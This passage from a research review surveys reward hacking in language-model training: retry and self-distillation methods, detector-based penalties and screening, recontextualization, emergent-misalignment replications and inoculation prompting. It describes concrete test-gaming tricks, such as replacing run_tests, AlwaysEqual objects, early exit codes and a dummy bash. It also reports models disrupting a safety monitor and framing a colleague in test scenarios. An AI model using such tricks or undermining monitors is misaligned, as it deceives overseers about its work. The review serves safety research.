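The difference is weak evidence that retrying made tampering more likely. If the two runs that tampered were picked at random from the six, both would be retry runs one time in five. Only one of the single-attempt runs got through all four training tasks. It never tampered in 1,024 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and tampering was very rare in the retry runs too. McKee-Reid and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft that retrying "increases" the tendency to game, but changed this to "may increase" in the later version.

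That one completed run also shows that single attempts can be enough to teach a model to game a task. After fine-tuning on just 19 samples from the first version of the false-report task, the model gamed the second version in 85 per cent of attempts, up from 1 per cent. The two versions were nearly identical, and each used one fixed prompt, so this is a weak test of generalization. But it suggests that retrying mattered mainly because it supplied enough samples for training to continue. Single attempts might have produced the same result with a larger budget, and McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that more computing power could change the results.

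Like the 15-round experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, this one leaves out competition from honest solutions. It therefore shows how feedback can bring a rare strategy into the training set, but it can't show whether that strategy would then outgrow honest solutions. It also doesn't separate the effect of seeing the reward from the effects of reflecting and rereading earlier attempts. The researchers trained only one model, with default settings, on as few as 10 samples at a time.

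### Newer methods built on corrected attempts

*A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, describes several later methods in which a model uses compiler errors, failed tests or human criticism to correct its output and is then trained on the corrected version.

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to the loop of McKee-Reid and colleagues. The model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a reflection and makes a second attempt guided by that reflection. Reinforcement learning then rewards both attempts and the reflection, and a separate fine-tuning step teaches the model to produce the successful second attempt from the original task alone. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) already uses a version of this method as a baseline.

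Some of the gains are large. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Qwen3-4B scored 0.87 with this method and 0.06 with ordinary RLVR. Replacing the written reflection with the first attempt and a general instruction to improve lowered the score to 0.59. Shi and colleagues did not report any measure of gaming. Their tasks were two grid games and a set of factual questions, which give a model far fewer ways to cheat than a writable test file does.

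Shi and colleagues' method also stores reflections that led to a success and shows them to the model on later tasks. For one of the two models, Sokoban scores were slightly better without this memory (0.24 against 0.20), and they suggest that the memory may have spread early mistakes. A reflection describing a successful hack would also be stored, and it could then affect many tasks at once, like the shared wrong answer in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

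SDPO, the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), uses the model with feedback as a teacher and trains the model without feedback on the teacher's token probabilities. It finds solutions to hard pass-or-fail tasks faster than strong alternatives. The paper warns that a model may fail to learn from misleading feedback, which is a different danger from learning a hack.

In programming, SDPO's feedback includes errors on particular test cases, so a model might learn the expected outputs instead of how to solve the problem. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) checks for this by training Qwen3-8B with some of each problem's tests and holding back the rest. The score rose by 23.1 points on the tests used in training, and most of that gain carried over to the held-out tests for the same problems. A program that only returned memorized outputs would have failed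 the held-out tests, so memorization can't account for most of the improvement. The check would not detect a trick that works on every test.

Baronio and colleagues' work on GPU kernels gives more direct evidence about gaming. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. They attribute this to the extra weight GRPO gives to rare passes, since the hacked kernels were probably the only ones to earn a reward. They switched to a stronger model and added strict format checks. They don't report how often the hacks occurred or compare hacking with and without retries.

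In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to revise each kernel over three turns, reading errors and timing data in between, and rewarded correct, fast code. One hack was to write a kernel that looked like an optimization but that the program never called. The researchers added a check that recorded which kernels actually ran and rejected programs that ran none. With the check in place, hacking by their 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 20 per cent to 3 per cent during training. In a separate comparison, a smaller model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps.

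Training on revised attempts can coincide with less gaming when the checker catches the hack. Liu and colleagues don't report a hacking rate for the run without the check, and they compared one-turn with three-turn training only by how many fast, correct kernels each produced. Running both kinds of training with a check that records hacks but doesn't affect the reward would show whether feedback makes this hack spread faster.

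## Removing the hacks before training

If training strengthens whatever passes the checker, the obvious remedy is to remove the solutions that gamed it. In Countdown-Code, deleting the teacher model's cheats before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero. However, those cheats were easy to identify, and they came from a different model than the one being trained. In two other experiments, models learned to game tests even though the researchers had removed every gamed solution.

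### A test function the model can replace

In a benchmark published in late 2025, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode. Each prompt mentioned in passing that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. It did not mention that the model could define a function with the same name, which would then replace the real one. For the median task, a hack would look like this:

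```python
def median(xs):
    return xs[0]       # wrong

def run_tests():
    pass               # replaces the real tests
```

The real tests never run, so the program passes. The researchers counted an attempt as a hack only if it replaced the function, passed its own version and failed the real tests. If a correct program also replaced the function, they counted it as correct.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of attempts, or about once every four training steps at 256 attempts per step. That was enough for hacks to outnumber correct solutions in every run after roughly 80 to 100 steps. In evaluations after 200 steps, the model hacked 79 per cent of the time, and in another 14 per cent it solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. The evaluations used other function names, so the model had learned more than to write `run_tests`. One outside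 researcher reproduced the effect, but another user of the published code saw almost no hacking.

### Penalties and screening

The researchers compared two ways of using a detector that flags hacks. A penalty subtracts 3 points from a flagged attempt, which cancels the reward for correct code and leaves only 0.5 points for proper formatting. Screening leaves the flagged attempt out of the update, so the model learns nothing from it. Screening is closer to filtering a fine-tuning set.

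They used a perfect detector, which relied on the real tests, and made worse versions by randomly flipping 10 or 30 per cent of its verdicts. They also tried two detectors that a developer could have in practice. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a language model acting as a judge. They ran each combination three times.

| Detector | With a penalty | With screening |
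|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacks after training | 0.9% hacks after training |
| Probe | 0% hacks after training | Hacking took over in one run of three |
| Language-model judge | No run above 20% hacks | Hacking took over in two runs of three |

Across all the detectors, hacking rose above 20 per cent in four runs with screening and one with a penalty. The penalty run used the detector with 90 per cent accuracy, and its group of three runs averaged 15 per cent. Most runs either stayed near zero or jumped to between 40 and 60 per cent, so an average of three runs is a rough guide at best.

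Screening left the model better at programming than penalties did. Before training, the model solved about 12 per cent of the test problems. With the perfect detector, both methods ended with higher scores than ordinary training with the loophole closed, which surprised the researchers. Less accurate detectors led to lower scores, but at equal accuracy the screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than the penalized ones (with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 4.3). When a detector wrongly flags a legitimate solution, a penalty discourages the model from writing good code, while screening only removes that solution from training.

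Screening out too many attempts is also dangerous. In one failed run, the probe eventually screened out more than half of them, and the few hacks it missed made up most of what was left for the model to learn from.

### How accurate the filter has to be

The odds rule gives a rough answer for a single round of filtering and fine-tuning. Suppose that hacks always pass the tests, that honest attempts pass with probability $p$, and that the detector is right with probability $r$ on both. A hack survives the filter with probability $1-r$, and an honest attempt enters the training set with probability $rp$. Gaming shrinks only if the first is smaller, which requires

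$$r>\frac{1}{1+p}.$$

To keep gaming from growing, the detector has to be more than 83 per cent accurate on problems that the model solves 20 per cent of the time, and more than 99 per cent accurate on problems that it solves 1 per cent of the time. So a detector that works well on average could still let gaming grow on the hardest problems.

Penalties have a similar threshold. With the 90 per cent detector, nine hacks in ten earn 0.5 points and the tenth earns 3.5, an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 points plus $3p$, minus an average of 0.3 for false alarms. The two are equal when $p$ is 20 per cent, roughly how often Qwen solved the training problems at the start. In the run where this penalty failed, the researchers noticed that hacks were earning more than honest failures. They calculated that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average for a hack to −0.1, but it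 would also have punished wrongly flagged solutions more severely.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), who created the benchmark, later tested how much a model's initial rate of honest success affects whether it learns to hack. They trained the same model with ten random seeds per condition for up to 400 steps. With no detector, all ten runs ended in hacking on problems that the model initially solved 20 per cent of the time, compared with six of ten on an equally large set that it initially solved 49 per cent of the time. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier problems barely changed their hacking rates, so the easier problems do not appear to have merely delayed hacking.

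These calculations assume that the detector's mistakes are random, but real detectors' mistakes have patterns. In the later study, penalties from detectors with random errors, even at 70 per cent accuracy, limited hacking at least as well as penalties from a real probe or judge of similar or higher accuracy. Most runs with those real detectors still ended in hacking. The model also learned more about programming when the judge was more capable. It solved 19.4 per cent of test problems after training with penalties from GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7 per cent for the less capable Qwen3 235B.

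Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but 40 per cent of runs with the strongest graded penalty collapsed into producing only wrong answers.

### A perfect filter that failed in four runs of ten

Screening with perfect labels looked safe in the 2025 benchmark, apart from a slow rise in hacks. With more seeds and longer training, it failed in four out of ten runs. The earlier result may have been partly luck, since a method that fails 40 per cent of the time has a 22 per cent chance of no failures in three runs.

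The filter removed every program that met the definition of a hack, but it kept correct programs that also replaced the test function, as well as programs that replaced it and still failed their own tests. In the run that Wong and colleagues show in detail, these two kinds eventually made up most of the samples left after filtering. Once a model replaces the function nearly every time, any wrong answer it gives is likely to be a hack.

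This explains why the habit of replacing tests could survive, but not why it grew. Screening may have encouraged it. Suppose, for example, that the model solves 20 per cent of problems whether or not it replaces the test function, and that of 100 attempts that replace it, 20 are correct, 75 are wrong but pass their own tests, and 5 are wrong and fail them. The filter drops the 75 hacks. Of the 25 attempts left, 20 are correct, a success rate of 80 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among attempts that leave the function alone.

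Replacing the tests did not help the model solve problems, but it is correlated with success in the screened data, so GRPO makes it more common. If the researchers had kept the 75 hacks and scored them as failures, both groups would have succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and GRPO would not have reinforced replacing the tests. A 3-point penalty has almost the same effect, because it leaves a detected hack with the same 0.5 points as an honest failure. This may be why penalties worked better than screening when the detector was perfect.

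The problem would be smaller in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which doesn't train on failed attempts anyway. The training set would include 20 of every 100 attempts of either sort, so training would not change how often the model replaces the tests.

A stricter filter could drop every program that defines the test function, correct or not. Wong and colleagues tried a version of this with a model that answered patients' medical questions. The model earned full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer and half for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient had suggested. A penalty from a probe for flattery did not reduce how often the model agreed with patients' mistakes. The researchers then set the probe to flag far more responses, screened these out instead of penalizing them, and used easier questions. The rate of agreement with patients' mistakes fell by 22.4 points, to the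 level of a model trained without the flawed reward, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

At that setting, the probe caught 75 per cent of hacks in a separate test but also flagged 48 per cent of other responses, so the developer has to be willing to discard many legitimate responses. The same approach worked much less well when the model wrote biographies and earned extra reward for detail, which led it to invent facts. It cut the rate of biographies with invented facts by only 9 points, and screening gave a slightly worse result than a penalty would have.

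### Honest answers from a prompt that encouraged gaming

In another experiment from 2025, the researchers removed gamed answers from a fine-tuning set rather than during reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-4o-mini short Python tasks and showed it the tests, one of which was incorrect. For example, a task might ask for the smallest of three numbers while a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. Honest answers failed the incorrect test, so an ordinary checker would have rejected the answers the researchers wanted to keep.

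They prepared the data as follows:

1. They added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the task, which told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong ones. It warned that the model would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, the model gamed 28 per cent of its answers.
2. They drew ten answers per task, used a language-model judge to choose honest ones, and deleted any gamed answers that were left.
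3. They inspected the data by hand and removed two or three gamed answers that the judge had missed. The final set had 146 examples.
4. They deleted the encouraging prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the tasks, each with the model's reasoning and its honest answer.

After training on honest data with the encouraging prompt removed, the model gamed new tasks of the same kind significantly more often than the original model. Training on the same data with the prompt left in, as a control, reduced gaming, so the difference must come from removing the prompt.

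The researchers also trained on gamed answers only. Without the encouraging prompt, these produced the most gaming. With the prompt left in, they produced only slightly more gaming than honest answers had produced without it. A commenter objected to this comparison because keeping the prompt teaches the model to follow such instructions rather than to game tests unasked. The objection is fair, but it does not affect the comparison between the two honest sets.

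### What the filter kept

This filter examined only the model's answers, not the reasoning that preceded them. According to a language-model judge, half of the reasoning passages in the honest data mentioned a test case, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent identified a test as wrong. Most were innocent. The researchers published ten at random and considered two suspicious and one borderline.

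In one of the suspicious examples, the model had to write a function that returns the largest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected the first number even though another was larger, and it planned to return the first number in certain cases to pass. But the program it wrote always returned the largest. The filter kept this as an honest answer, much as screening on LeetCode kept correct programs that had replaced the test function.

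Selecting answers does select reasoning to some extent, because some reasoning leads to gaming more often. Let $c$ be the encouraging prompt, $z$ a passage of reasoning, and $h(z)$ the probability that it ends in a gamed answer. If the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning, the reasoning in the filtered data follows

$$q(z\mid x)\propto \pi(z\mid x,c)\,\bigl(1-h(z)\bigr).$$

The prompt makes reasoning that leads to gaming more common, and the filter then makes it rarer, but the prompt may have the greater effect.

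Suppose the model dwells on the tests in 10 per cent of attempts without the encouraging prompt and in 60 per cent with it. It games the tests in 40 per cent of the attempts where it dwells on them and in 2 per cent of the others. Without the prompt, it games about 6 per cent of tasks. Once the gamed attempts are removed from those made with the prompt, 48 per cent of the remaining attempts contain reasoning that dwells on the tests. If the model learns to reason like this but still games at the same rate after each kind of reasoning, its gaming without the prompt rises to 20 per cent, even though no training example contained gaming.

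A model that imitated the data perfectly would never game the tests, because every example ends honestly. The result therefore depends on the model learning the reasoning faster than the honest endings. In the example, gaming rises unless training cuts the chance of gaming after each kind of reasoning by more than about 70 per cent. A commenter suggested that training might not cut it that much because the model already tended to give honest answers, so it had less to learn from them than from the unusual reasoning.

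### Tests on other models

Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a model that has it, even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. The encouraging prompt may have put GPT-4o-mini into a state that left traces throughout its output, including in passages that never mention a test. Researchers expect this transfer mainly between copies of the same model.

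To separate the two explanations, the researchers fine-tuned other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. When the training data left out the encouraging prompt, gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both gamed often before training. In every model, though, training without the prompt led to more gaming than training with it. Subliminal learning between copies of one model can't explain this effect in the other models, so something in the readable text must matter. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may also contribute there.

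The fall in the two GPT-4.1 models fits the explanation based on reasoning. If a model dwells on the tests in 60 per cent of attempts before training, its gaming rate is 25 per cent under the same invented numbers. Training on data in which 48 per cent of the reasoning dwells on tests would lower that rate to 20 per cent, and the honest endings would lower it further. Whether filtered data increases gaming therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

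### Objections to the experiment

Some readers doubted that the data was free of gaming, because a language model had done most of the filtering. The hand inspection, which was feasible with 146 examples, makes leftover gaming less likely. The researchers had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model reasoned and then picked one of two programs. Only one of the programs gamed the tests, so no judge was needed to tell which the model had picked.

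Another objection was that filtering may have removed the tasks that are easiest to game, leaving tasks where the model talks about gaming because it cannot do it. The researchers replied that they had sampled ten answers per task. Even if the model games a task 80 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one honest answer, so filtering should have removed few tasks.

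A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison in which the model trains on the programs alone. If the model learns gaming from the reasoning, training without it should mostly stop the rise in gaming. If gaming still rose, the model would have to be learning it from the programs themselves. Several commenters asked for this experiment, and one of the researchers agreed that it would be valuable. Another useful check would be to rewrite the reasoning to leave out the tests. The researcher predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by about 40 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and 70 per cent in the other models, but made these guesses before any such experiment.

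The change of prompt is also unusual, since few developers would urge a model to game tests and then train on what it wrote. The researchers say that this is almost certainly not why the leading models game tests today. But sampling in one context and training in another is common. STaR deletes the hint from its training examples, and some methods based on retries delete the error messages. If those messages lead a model to think about how to satisfy the tests, removing the gamed programs could still leave that thinking in the data. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, and error messages encourage gaming much less than an instruction to game does.

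### Reversing the change of prompt

The researchers called this change of prompt *recontextualization*, and they later reversed its direction to reduce gaming. In the later method, the model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The developer then pairs those answers with a prompt that is more tolerant of misbehaviour and trains the model on the pairs with reinforcement learning. The model learns to act as if it had been told not to game, even when the prompt permits gaming. Inoculation prompting also uses a permissive prompt in training, but in its usual reinforcement-learning form, the model writes its answers under that prompt too.

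The researchers report that the reversed method reduces gaming without changing the reward. The account based on reasoning would predict this, since a prompt that discourages gaming should produce less reasoning about how to satisfy the tests. The method also needs no detector, so developers can use it where hacks are hard to recognize. But the reward is still flawed, so if the model games a test despite the prompt, training reinforces that attempt like any other pass.

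## Does learned reward hacking become wider misbehaviour? Three open experiments

None of the remedies in the previous section reliably keeps every gamed attempt out of training, so it matters what else a model learns when gaming is rewarded. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack coding tasks through reinforcement learning also misbehaved in very different settings, for example by sabotaging safety research. This spread of misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment, and Taylor and colleagues had already found it in models fine-tuned on another model's hacks. Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so outsiders could not tell how general the result was. In 2026, three teams tested it on models whose weights anyone can download. One found some misalignment, another found almost none, and the third found a clear rise.

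### Three planted loopholes

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competition programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of them. The models therefore had little chance of earning a reward honestly.

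They could earn it through any of three loopholes. A program could exit with the code that signals success before any test ran. It could add a configuration file that made the test framework report every test as passed. Or it could return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, which for the median task would look like this:

```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

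def median(xs):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

The models learned about the loopholes in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the researchers described the loopholes in the system prompt and asked the model not to use them. In the other version, they fine-tuned the model beforehand on about 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and research papers that described the loopholes, a technique called *synthetic document fine-tuning*. The coding prompts in this version did not mention the loopholes.

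With the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most of the settings the researchers tried. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The researchers then looked for misbehaviour with two sets of questions and two invented scenarios. In Monitor Disruption, a company is about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and the model has a chance to stop the installation. In Frame Colleague, the model works for an investment firm that will expand the AI's role if one more human manager turns out to have broken the rules, and it can invent the evidence. The table gives the percentage of responses that Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, classified as misaligned. The last row comes from a version with both documents and prompt, which the researchers ran by mistake.

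| Run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | 4.4 | 10.5 | 3 | 71 | 14.8 |

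Frame Colleague accounts for 84 per cent of the total in the first row and 80 per cent in the last. Two runs of the same recipe differed by 26 points on it. In the main prompted runs, the highest average was 6.4 per cent, again mostly from the two scenarios.

Golechha and colleagues dropped two of Anthropic's six tests because they did not suit open models. One required the model to decipher a coded message, which most open models could not do. But the reported averages equal the sum of the four remaining results divided by six. Dividing by four would give 19 per cent for the first row and 22 per cent for the last.

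### The no-hack baselines

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to hacking, for instance by weakening its earlier safety training. To separate the two effects, Golechha and colleagues trained further copies of the model on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, so that only a correct program earned the reward for passing. If hacking causes the misbehaviour, the copies that hacked should score higher for misbehaviour than these baselines.

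Most did in the prompted version, on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague, although the increase was minimal for GPT-OSS 120B. With documents, the increase was statistically significant for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, despite the 65 per cent in the table, because the baseline copy had also become more misaligned. In the accidental version with both sources of information, three models scored significantly higher than their comparison models and GPT-OSS 120B scored significantly lower.

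The documents alone raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. A comparison with the original models would therefore have counted some misbehaviour caused by the documents as an effect of hacking.

Even the baselines may not match perfectly. A model that almost never solves the problems honestly has few passes to learn from once the loopholes are closed, so the hacking copies could have changed more simply because they received more training signal. A stricter baseline would use problems easy enough for the honest copy to earn rewards about as often as the hacking copies do.

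For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the training that first revealed emergent misalignment in other models. Its average rose by only about 4 points. Compared with that rise, the effects of hacking were not small, and emergent misalignment may be hard to produce in Olmo.

### Varied tasks and no hints

A model can easily memorize three loopholes that work on every problem. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov wanted tasks on which a model would have to work out how to cheat, because they expected this to teach it something more general. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on varied coding environments. They did not use prompts or documents to tell the models about the flaws in these environments.

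Both GPT-OSS and Kimi found ways to cheat anyway. They overwrote tests, read the expected outputs from files, and computed answers before a timer started. When asked to write a compression program, a model might save the original data in a separate file and return a short string as the "compressed" version. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first, while Kimi never openly stated that it would cheat.

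One environment tested programs in many ways so that no single trick would work on every test. The only thing the tests had in common was that they ran a command and treated exit code 0 as a pass. GPT-OSS learned to replace the computer's command interpreter, `bash`, with a dummy program that always returned 0. This trick did not become the most common one, though the researchers think it might have with longer training.

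Hacking carried over to some new tasks. The trained models attempted hacks much more often than the original models in a chess game, on coding problems with impossible tests, and on the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, including those that did not involve code. In a new task about speeding up parallel calculations, the researchers expected the model to hack by using more processors than allowed, but it mostly hacked by doing the long calculations in advance.

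But the trained models showed essentially no wider misbehaviour. Both scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, although Kimi occasionally failed Monitor Disruption, as the original Kimi had. The trained models gave misaligned answers to the standard open-ended questions about 1 per cent of the time. An automated audit of GPT-OSS found no significant difference between the trained and original versions.

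Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to produce misalignment on purpose. Partway through training, they began telling the models in the prompt that hacking was profoundly unsafe and the mark of a broken model, so that every further hack would defy an explicit moral warning. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, and after about 50 steps the results on the misalignment tests had barely changed. The models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it rather than defy it.

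### A toolkit or a drive

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of tricks, with a slight preference for using them over honest work. If the models instead learned a general drive to get reward by whatever means a task offers, their gains on new tasks should be fairly even wherever there is a reward to game. If Yudelson and Ivanov are right, the gains should come mainly on tasks where a familiar trick fits.

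The gains were very uneven. During training, the models tried one strategy after another until something worked. In unfamiliar environments, they often tried the first exploit they thought of and stopped, even if it failed or they had misunderstood what earned the reward. In a maze task, a model could learn how to game the reward function by finding it in the files. Models rarely looked for it, but when they did, they gamed it successfully.

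That last detail complicates the conclusion, because a model that takes the most rewarding action whenever it sees one, but rarely explores, could really prefer reward and just be poor at searching for it. The researchers slightly penalized long responses during training, which might have discouraged exploration. They also suspect that a general drive would have earned more reward in training than the toolkit did, so its absence could reflect the limits of current models or too little training. They do not regard their result as evidence against the danger in future models.

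The evidence counts slightly against the prediction in *Physics of RL* that varied training favours general reward-seeking, but this is a loose test because the researchers did not train a matching model on a narrow set of tasks. However, researchers studying a much larger training run of OpenAI's o3 found that reward-seeking grew.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested how flexibly a hacking model switches tricks. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with the same three loopholes as the AISI experiment, without telling it about them. When about 40 per cent of its attempts were hacks, they copied the model and kept training each copy with a different loophole open and the other two closed. Within 60 steps, the copies were using the open loophole in 49 to 61 per cent of attempts. The copies became better at explaining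 how that loophole worked about 12 to 17 steps before they used it heavily.

This apparent adaptation does not require a general drive to game tests. If the model already used all three tricks occasionally, ordinary selection would make the one that still worked more common, as in the odds rule. A stronger test would be to open a fourth loophole of an unfamiliar kind.

Beigi and colleagues switched another copy of the model to an accurate reward. Hacking fell from 40 per cent to 6 within 20 steps, and later to 3. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Throughout the period with the accurate reward, the model could still explain, when asked, how a hack would pass. The accurate reward had reduced hacking without making the model forget how to do it, so a low hacking rate after a repair is a poor guide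 to how quickly the problem would return if a new task had the same flaw.

Whether a model has learned a toolkit of tricks or a drive to game tests also affects later rounds of self-training. In the odds rule, a toolkit raises the starting share of gaming only on new tasks where a known trick might work, while a drive would raise it on all tasks, including those with flaws nobody has noticed yet.

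### A clear rise with incorrect tests

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) obtained the result closest to Anthropic's. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered so that a correct program would fail. The system prompt described two ways to pass anyway, exiting early and hard-coding the expected outputs, without encouraging or forbidding either. Training lasted only 24 steps, and by the end the runs that had learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt.

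The researchers measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Two came from their own versions of Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague. The other eight came from Petri, an automated audit in which one model holds long, tempting conversations with another and a judge rates the results for behaviours such as deceiving the user or helping with misuse. The combined score is not a percentage of bad responses and cannot be compared directly with the AISI averages.

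Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to. Five hacking runs finished with misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Training with the loopholes closed did not produce the same increase. Jose and Stastny ran each prompted condition five times, so the comparison is more reliable than one based on one or two runs.

Much of the rise may still come from one test. The researchers repeated the analysis without Monitor Disruption, whose scenario critics have called unrealistic. On the remaining nine scores, the original Llama averaged 0.265 and the hacking runs averaged 0.298, a difference of 0.033. The researchers describe the pattern as similar but weaker. They had also chosen the eight Petri ratings partly because these distinguished between models, which makes differences easier to detect.

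### Documents that approve of hacking

Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to find out whether a developer could prevent the misalignment in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents from an imaginary world in which reward hacking is a respectable way to help developers find flaws. They fine-tuned Llama on these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary documents, and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

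The documents seemed to work at first. The model's answers favoured reward hacking, and continued to do so in a debate with another model. It also gave its own hacks better behaviour ratings than the original Llama did. Yet after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. Four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all above the highest of the five ordinary hacking runs. If the documents had made no difference, all four would outscore the other five by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

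Some of this misalignment was there before reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the score on Monitor Disruption from about 0 to 0.9, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Leaving that test out gives a fairer picture of what hacking added:

| Training | Score without Monitor Disruption |
|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 |
| Llama after learning to hack | 0.298 |
| Documents only | 0.298 |
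| Documents, then training with loopholes closed | 0.334 |
| Documents, then learning to hack | 0.432 |

The last two rows differ by 0.098, so most of the increase after the documents came from learning to hack rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Jose and Stastny suggest that Llama already associated hacking with bad behaviour from its original training, and that the documents strengthened this link while changing the model's statements about it. To check this, they wrote roughly 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. Hacking made Llama more consequentialist only after it had been trained on these documents. Synthetic documents can therefore shape what a model learns from hacking, at least when they introduce a new link.

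The researchers caution that they tested only one model and one set of tasks, and that their documents were a tiny fraction of Llama's original training data. A larger or more specific collection might have worked better. Their result still shows that asking a model for its opinion of hacking is a poor way to predict how hacking will change it.

### Permission in the prompt

Inoculation prompting, which permits the unwanted behaviour only during training, worked where the documents failed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced it for fine-tuning in separate October 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

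Jose and Stastny tried two permissive lines in the system prompt. In the first, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. In the second, they asked it to hack at every opportunity, because this would help the developers understand their environments, and described hacking as aligned behaviour in this case. Models trained with these lines still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to. Inoculation also helped the model trained on the approving documents, although the first line worked unreliably for that model.

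One explanation is that the prompt leaves training with less to change. Suppose a model hacks 1 per cent of the time without permission and 80 per cent with it. To reach 99 per cent, training has to raise the log-odds of hacking by 9.2 without permission, but by only 3.2 with it. A smaller change should have fewer side effects. In line with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of a behaviour before training tended to inoculate better. The correlation was 0.57 for reward hacking and between 0.57 and 0.90 in their other tests.

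That cannot be the full explanation, because the approving documents also made hacking easier to learn. Runs with these documents started hacking sooner than runs without them, nearly always within 10 to 15 steps, and ended up the most misaligned. How the model understands its instructions when it hacks also seems to matter. If the prompt permits hacking, a model that hacks is obeying, so training need not make it any more willing to act against its developers.

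A model may also come to associate hacking with the prompt used in training, whatever that prompt says. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Riché and Warncke attribute part of inoculation's effect to this. This association probably does not explain the difference between Jose and Stastny's runs with and without inoculation, since the runs without it also used a fixed system prompt, which described the loopholes.

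The AISI experiment appears to contradict these results. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a statement that hacking is misaligned to a request to hack. The model learned to hack under all six, and fastest when the prompt encouraged it. But runs with inoculation prompts produced the highest misalignment on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague.

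This is weak evidence against the method. The researchers ran each version only once, and they agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide margins of error made the results hard to interpret. They had also used a penalty that later seemed to reduce emergent misalignment, so there was little for inoculation to prevent. Jose and Stastny's result deserves more weight, at least for Llama, because they had a larger effect to reduce and ran each condition five times.

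### What inoculation leaves behind

Preventing wider misalignment is different from preventing hacking. The inoculated models in Countdown-Code, for example, still hacked whenever the permissive line was present. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* notes that Wong and colleagues found only partial protection against hacking in their reinforcement-learning experiments. Anthropic nevertheless uses inoculation, and its risk reports describe it in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

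Other prompts can also trigger the behaviour. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against the effects of insecure code by telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. It then behaved well with an ordinary prompt, but a prompt saying that it was evil brought the misalignment back. A prompt saying that it wrote *secure* code also did this to some extent.

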